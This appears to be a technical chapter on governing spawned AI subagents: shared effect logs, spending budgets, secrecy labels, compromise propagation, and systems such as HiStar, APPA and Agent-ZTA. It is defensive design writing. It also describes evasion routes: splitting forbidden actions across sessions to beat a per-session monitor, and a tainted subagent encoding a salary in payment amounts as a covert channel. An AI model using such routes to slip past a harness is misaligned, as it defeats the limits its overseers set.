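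Brewer and Nash warn against giving each combination of user and process its own row in the table, because a user could then reach two competing datasets through two processes. The row has to belong to the human user. For agents, this means that all the spawn trees a user starts should share one row. Muruaga's system keeps its record for only one session. Of the 24 attack variants in its adaptive tests, one succeeded, and it did so by splitting the forbidden actions between two sessions.

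A shared row can also be too strict. A firm could assign each of the two oil companies to its own subagent, keep the subagents isolated, and send their reports to different analysts. If the subagents share a row, the rule forbids this even though no one person learns both companies' secrets. If the firm only wants to keep the information apart, labels alone are enough. The shared row is for rules that limit what one person or organization may do in total.

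Labels can also prevent information from leaking between analysts through a shared dataset. Suppose one analyst may open the files of Oil Company A and Bank A, and another may open those of Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies Oil Company A's plans into Bank A's files, the second can read them there. Brewer and Nash therefore forbid an analyst to write to one dataset while able to read unsanitized information from another. With labels, the ordinary flow check also blocks this write, because {oil A, bank A} ⊑ {bank A} is false.

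### Three children and one budget

The payroll assistant has spent $300 of its $1,000 limit when it creates three subagents to pay invoices. If the assistant itself spends nothing more, the most that the tree can spend depends on what each subagent has in its log at the start:

| Each child's log | Limit left for each child | Most the tree can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | $1,000 | $300 + 3 × $1,000 = $3,300 |
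| A copy of the assistant's | $700 | $300 + 3 × $700 = $2,400 |
| The tree's shared log | A share of the same $700 | $1,000 |

With a limit of B, past spending of s and n children, the totals are s + nB for empty logs, s + n(B − s) for copies and B for a shared log. The assistant can raise either of the first two totals without limit by creating more children. A copied log lets every child spend the same $700, though it looks cautious because no child starts with more than its parent has left.

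Muruaga proves a theorem that has this gap. In his system, each resource is scored by how much damage its misuse could do, and each agent has a cumulative limit. A child must start with at least as much of the limit used up as its parent. He proves that the set of resources an agent can reach never grows from parent to child, which is useful if an attacker takes over one agent deep in the tree. But the theorem covers only one chain of delegations at a time. The three subagents with copied logs satisfy a rule of the same form, since $700 ≤ $700 on each chain, but together they still overspend. To limit the total, the harness has to count the siblings' spending together.

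The choice of log also matters for the other two rules. If the assistant changes a supplier's bank details and then creates a subagent with an empty log, the subagent can pay the supplier. A copied log prevents this only if the assistant changes the details before creating the subagent. Empty logs can also be too strict. If an employee has confirmed to the assistant that goods were delivered, a subagent with an empty log has no record of the confirmation and cannot pay for them. A shared log leads to the right decision in all of these cases.

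### Reporting when the child finishes

A harness could give each child a copy of the log and add the child's actions to the parent's log when the child finishes. This works if the children run one at a time. The first spends $700 and reports it, so the second starts with nothing left to spend.

If all three children run at once, each starts with a log that shows $300 and can pay $700 before any of them reports. By the time the harness adds up their reports, the tree may already have spent $2,400. A child that crashes may never report its spending. Each child also has to report only its own spending, because if each reported its whole log, the harness would count the original $300 four times.

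A shared log avoids these problems only if the harness checks and updates it in a single step. Suppose the tree has spent $700, and two subagents each ask to pay $300 at once. If the harness checks both requests before recording either payment, both pass and the total reaches $1,300. Muruaga's proof about forbidden pairs therefore assumes that the system handles requests one at a time, even when the agents run in parallel.

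*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) says it is "not obvious" what else a subagent should report, but concludes that the parent should at least receive the highest sensitivity level the subagent reached and any barrier tags it activated, so that the parent's later checks can use them. The paper leaves open how a subagent's violations should count against an organization's overall violation budget, since this depends on how the organization assigns responsibility. The spending limit leaves less room for choice, because the $1,000 belongs to the company, which loses the same amount whichever agent pays.

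### Reserving a share in advance

Another solution is to divide the remaining money before the children start. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses this rule for computing costs. If agent A has a budget B(A), has spent c(A) itself, and gives its children budgets B(1), …, B(n), then

c(A) + B(1) + … + B(n) ≤ B(A).

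The rule keeps the whole tree within the first agent's budget, by induction. An agent without children cannot spend more than its own budget. If each child's subtree stays within that child's budget, then A's subtree spends at most c(A) + B(1) + … + B(n), which is no more than B(A). Retries and changes of plan draw on the same budgets, so an agent cannot get more money by failing and starting again. L3M's fuel loans work in a similar way.

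For example, the assistant could give each subagent $200 and keep $100. The subagents can then run at the same time without consulting a shared log or each other. But a subagent with a $250 invoice cannot pay it, even if the other two have spent nothing. The assistant can reduce this problem by looking at the invoices before it divides the money, or by reclaiming unspent shares as subagents finish.

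Reservation also works for some rules about doing a thing only once. If the assistant assigns each invoice to only one subagent, two subagents cannot both pay it. The harness cannot enforce the rule about bank details this way, because it cannot divide "never after" into shares. It would have to withhold one of the two powers from the whole tree or keep a shared log.

### Storage quotas in HiStar

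HiStar reserves storage in a similar way. Every object has a quota that limits its size, and a container's usage includes the full quotas of the objects inside it, even if they don't use all that space. If a program puts a container with a 20-megabyte quota inside one of its own, the outer container's usage immediately rises by at least 20 megabytes. When an object belongs to two containers, HiStar counts its full quota against both. This overstates the total but ensures that each container has enough space reserved for the object.

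In Zeldovich and colleagues' design, when a client's thread makes a tainted copy of the signing service, the copy is kept in the client's storage, because using the service's storage could leak the client's data. The client creates a tainted container in its own storage before the call, and the copy counts against that container's quota.

Reducing a child's storage quota can leak information to the parent. If a parent asks to reduce the quota by five megabytes, the request fails when the child has less than five megabytes unused. A child could therefore encode a secret, such as a salary, in how much it stores, and the parent could read it by asking for reductions of different sizes. To prevent this, HiStar allows a thread to reduce an object's quota only if the thread may read that object. An increase needs no such check because its success does not depend on how much storage the object has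 used.

The same problem would arise if the payroll assistant reclaimed unspent money from a subagent that had read the salaries. The unspent amount could encode a salary, so the assistant would have to take on the payroll taint before learning how much was left.

### One log for the whole tree in APPA

APPA gives each branch its own label but keeps one log of completed effects for the whole spawn tree. If the parent abandons a child, it never sees what the child read, so the child's taint can be discarded along with its transcript. But abandoning the child doesn't undo a payment it made, so the payment has to stay in the log. Otherwise, an agent could get around a spending limit by paying through a child and then abandoning it.

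APPA adds an effect to the log only when a tool reports success, so a call that fails or has an unclear result adds nothing. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that the log can therefore miss something that did happen. Suppose a subagent pays a $400 invoice and the connection drops before the bank confirms it. The log shows no payment, so another subagent can pay the invoice again. The researchers recommend checking unclear results with the outside service, or attaching a unique key to each request so that the service ignores a repeat.

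Muruaga's system records an action when admitting it, before it runs, and does not act if the audit log is unreachable. It would count the $400 payment whatever the bank reported, but it would also count payments that failed. Neither policy is right for every rule. When an action's outcome is unclear, it is safer to assume that it succeeded for a spending limit or a "never after" rule, but that it failed for an "only after" rule, since the assistant should not pay for goods when the delivery confirmation may never have arrived. A harness could record the attempt and its outcome separately, then make the safer assumption for each rule when the outcome is unclear.

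Recording only successes also means that two branches could both pass a no_prior test before either one's payment is logged. If a harness runs branches in parallel, it needs to reserve the amount or the invoice number from when it approves a call until it knows the result.

Some Bench-Corp tasks include rules about order and about doing something exactly once. But both reduced versions of APPA that Kravchenko and colleagues tested kept the shared log, so the results do not show how much the log contributed.

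### Sharing news of a compromise

A log of completed effects is not enough when an agent is later found to have been under an attacker's control. Suppose the assistant creates a subagent to pay invoices, and a monitor later finds that the assistant was following a planted instruction when it wrote the task prompt. The subagent's permissions are still valid and nothing in its own log looks wrong, but it may be carrying out the attacker's plan.

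Khan and Syed (2026), in *Agent-ZTA*, propose a system that passes such news in both directions along a chain of delegations. They distinguish the powers an agent received, D, from those it may use at time t, E(t), and require E(t) ⊆ D. A security event can therefore reduce the powers an agent may use, and a recovery can restore those powers, but neither can give the agent a power it never received.

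News of a problem with a parent can restrict its descendants. News of a problem with a child can restrict the parent, but only in work that depends on that child. Each branch of work is in one of three modes: normal, restricted or "jail", which allows only a short list of safe operations. Khan and Syed illustrate this with a user who delegates to agent A, which delegates to B, which delegates to C. C may read and write a certain resource, and the policy treats A's condition as relevant to writing but not to reading:

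| Situation | What C may do |
|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Read and write |
| A monitor reports that A is in a degraded condition | Read only |
| The record of A's condition is missing or out of date | Read only |
| C takes in untrusted input and its branch goes into jail mode | No writing on this branch; other branches are unaffected |
| An agent outside this chain is in a degraded condition | Read and write |

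These examples trace the rules step by step, but Khan and Syed report no experiments, so there is no evidence yet of how often the system would stop an attack or interrupt legitimate work. The system also relies on another program to detect the problem, and it cannot reverse actions an agent has already completed.

Restricting only the dependent branch is sensible for the payroll assistant. If a subagent finds a planted instruction on the supplier's page, the harness should stop payments to that supplier but has no reason to stop another subagent from looking up an exchange rate. Deciding what depends on what is difficult. Everything the assistant does after reading the subagent's summary may depend on that summary, which is the assumption behind the rule for labelled answers. An attacker could also plant an obvious attack to make the harness suspend a branch of legitimate work.

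### The log as a way to leak secrets

A shared log can conflict with secrecy labels, because a tainted child can write to the log and an untainted parent can learn what the child wrote. Suppose the assistant has the label {} and its subagent, which has read the salaries, has the label {payroll}. The $1,000 limit also covers salary advances, which the subagent pays through an internal system labelled {payroll}. To reveal a salary of $52,000, the subagent pays an advance of $52. When the assistant asks the harness how much of the limit remains, the answer is $648 instead of $700, so the assistant learns the salary while its label remains {}.

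Even if the balance is hidden, the assistant can learn about the subagent's spending by trying to pay a $700 invoice, which will succeed only if the subagent has spent nothing. A refusal leaks one bit, much as a missing message does in a system with floating labels. A "never after" rule leaks in the same way, since the assistant can infer from a refusal that the subagent has done the earlier action. APPA's proof that a branch does not change its parent's label does not rule out these leaks, because Kravchenko and colleagues treat covert channels created by a malicious model as out of scope.

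The conflict arises only when an effect is more secret than the agent whose request depends on it. If someone with the right to remove the payroll taint has already approved a payment as public, logging the payment reveals nothing further. For other effects, a harness has several options:

| How the harness handles tainted spending | Does the $1,000 limit hold? | What an untainted agent can learn | Main cost |
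|---|---|---|---|
| It counts all spending in every check | Yes | The balance, or one bit from each refusal | Secrets leak |
| It ignores tainted spending when it checks untainted agents | No, the total can reach $1,700 | Nothing | Overspending |
| It requires an agent to take on the payroll taint before each check | Yes | Nothing | The agent can no longer use the web or email suppliers |
| It divides the limit before anyone reads the salaries | Yes | Nothing | Unspent money may be stuck |
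| It answers a limited number of checks | Yes | At most one bit from each yes-or-no answer | Someone must approve the leak |

The $1,700 total in the second row consists of $300 of past spending, $700 that the subagent spends, and $700 that the assistant spends because its checks leave out the subagent's payments. In the third row, the assistant must take on the taint before the check, because a label that changed only after a refusal would reveal the outcome. Limiting the number of answers does little to protect a salary, because ten yes-or-no answers can reveal it.

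Dividing the limit is usually the best choice for money. An untainted agent can still pass unused money to a tainted one later, because information may flow in that direction. Moving money the other way requires someone with the right to remove the taint.

HiStar's login system limits password guesses by combining a division like this with a log. The code that checks a guess carries the password's taint, so it cannot write to the ordinary log. Instead, the system logs each login attempt before the check begins and creates a separate, tainted counter for the guesses within that attempt. If each attempt allows three guesses and the log shows 20 attempts, there have been at most 60 guesses, but the log doesn't reveal the actual number.

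A harness could do the same with money. When the untainted assistant lends a subagent $200, the shared log records the loan, and a counter labelled {payroll} records what the subagent spends. Every check on an untainted agent then counts the full $200 as spent.

The method also works for "never after" rules if the harness logs the power to act instead of the action. Suppose the assistant gives a subagent the right to change a supplier's bank details and lets it read the salaries. The harness then blocks every other agent in the tree from paying that supplier, whether or not the subagent changes the details. Like Denning's solution for a process that ends, this rule is based on what could have happened instead of what did. It will block some legitimate payments, but fewer if the subagent has the right to change only one supplier's details. For an "only after" rule, the harness has to assume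 the opposite, that the action has not happened. If the subagent records a delivery confirmation under the payroll taint, that confirmation cannot count towards an untainted agent's payment until someone with the right to remove the taint releases it.
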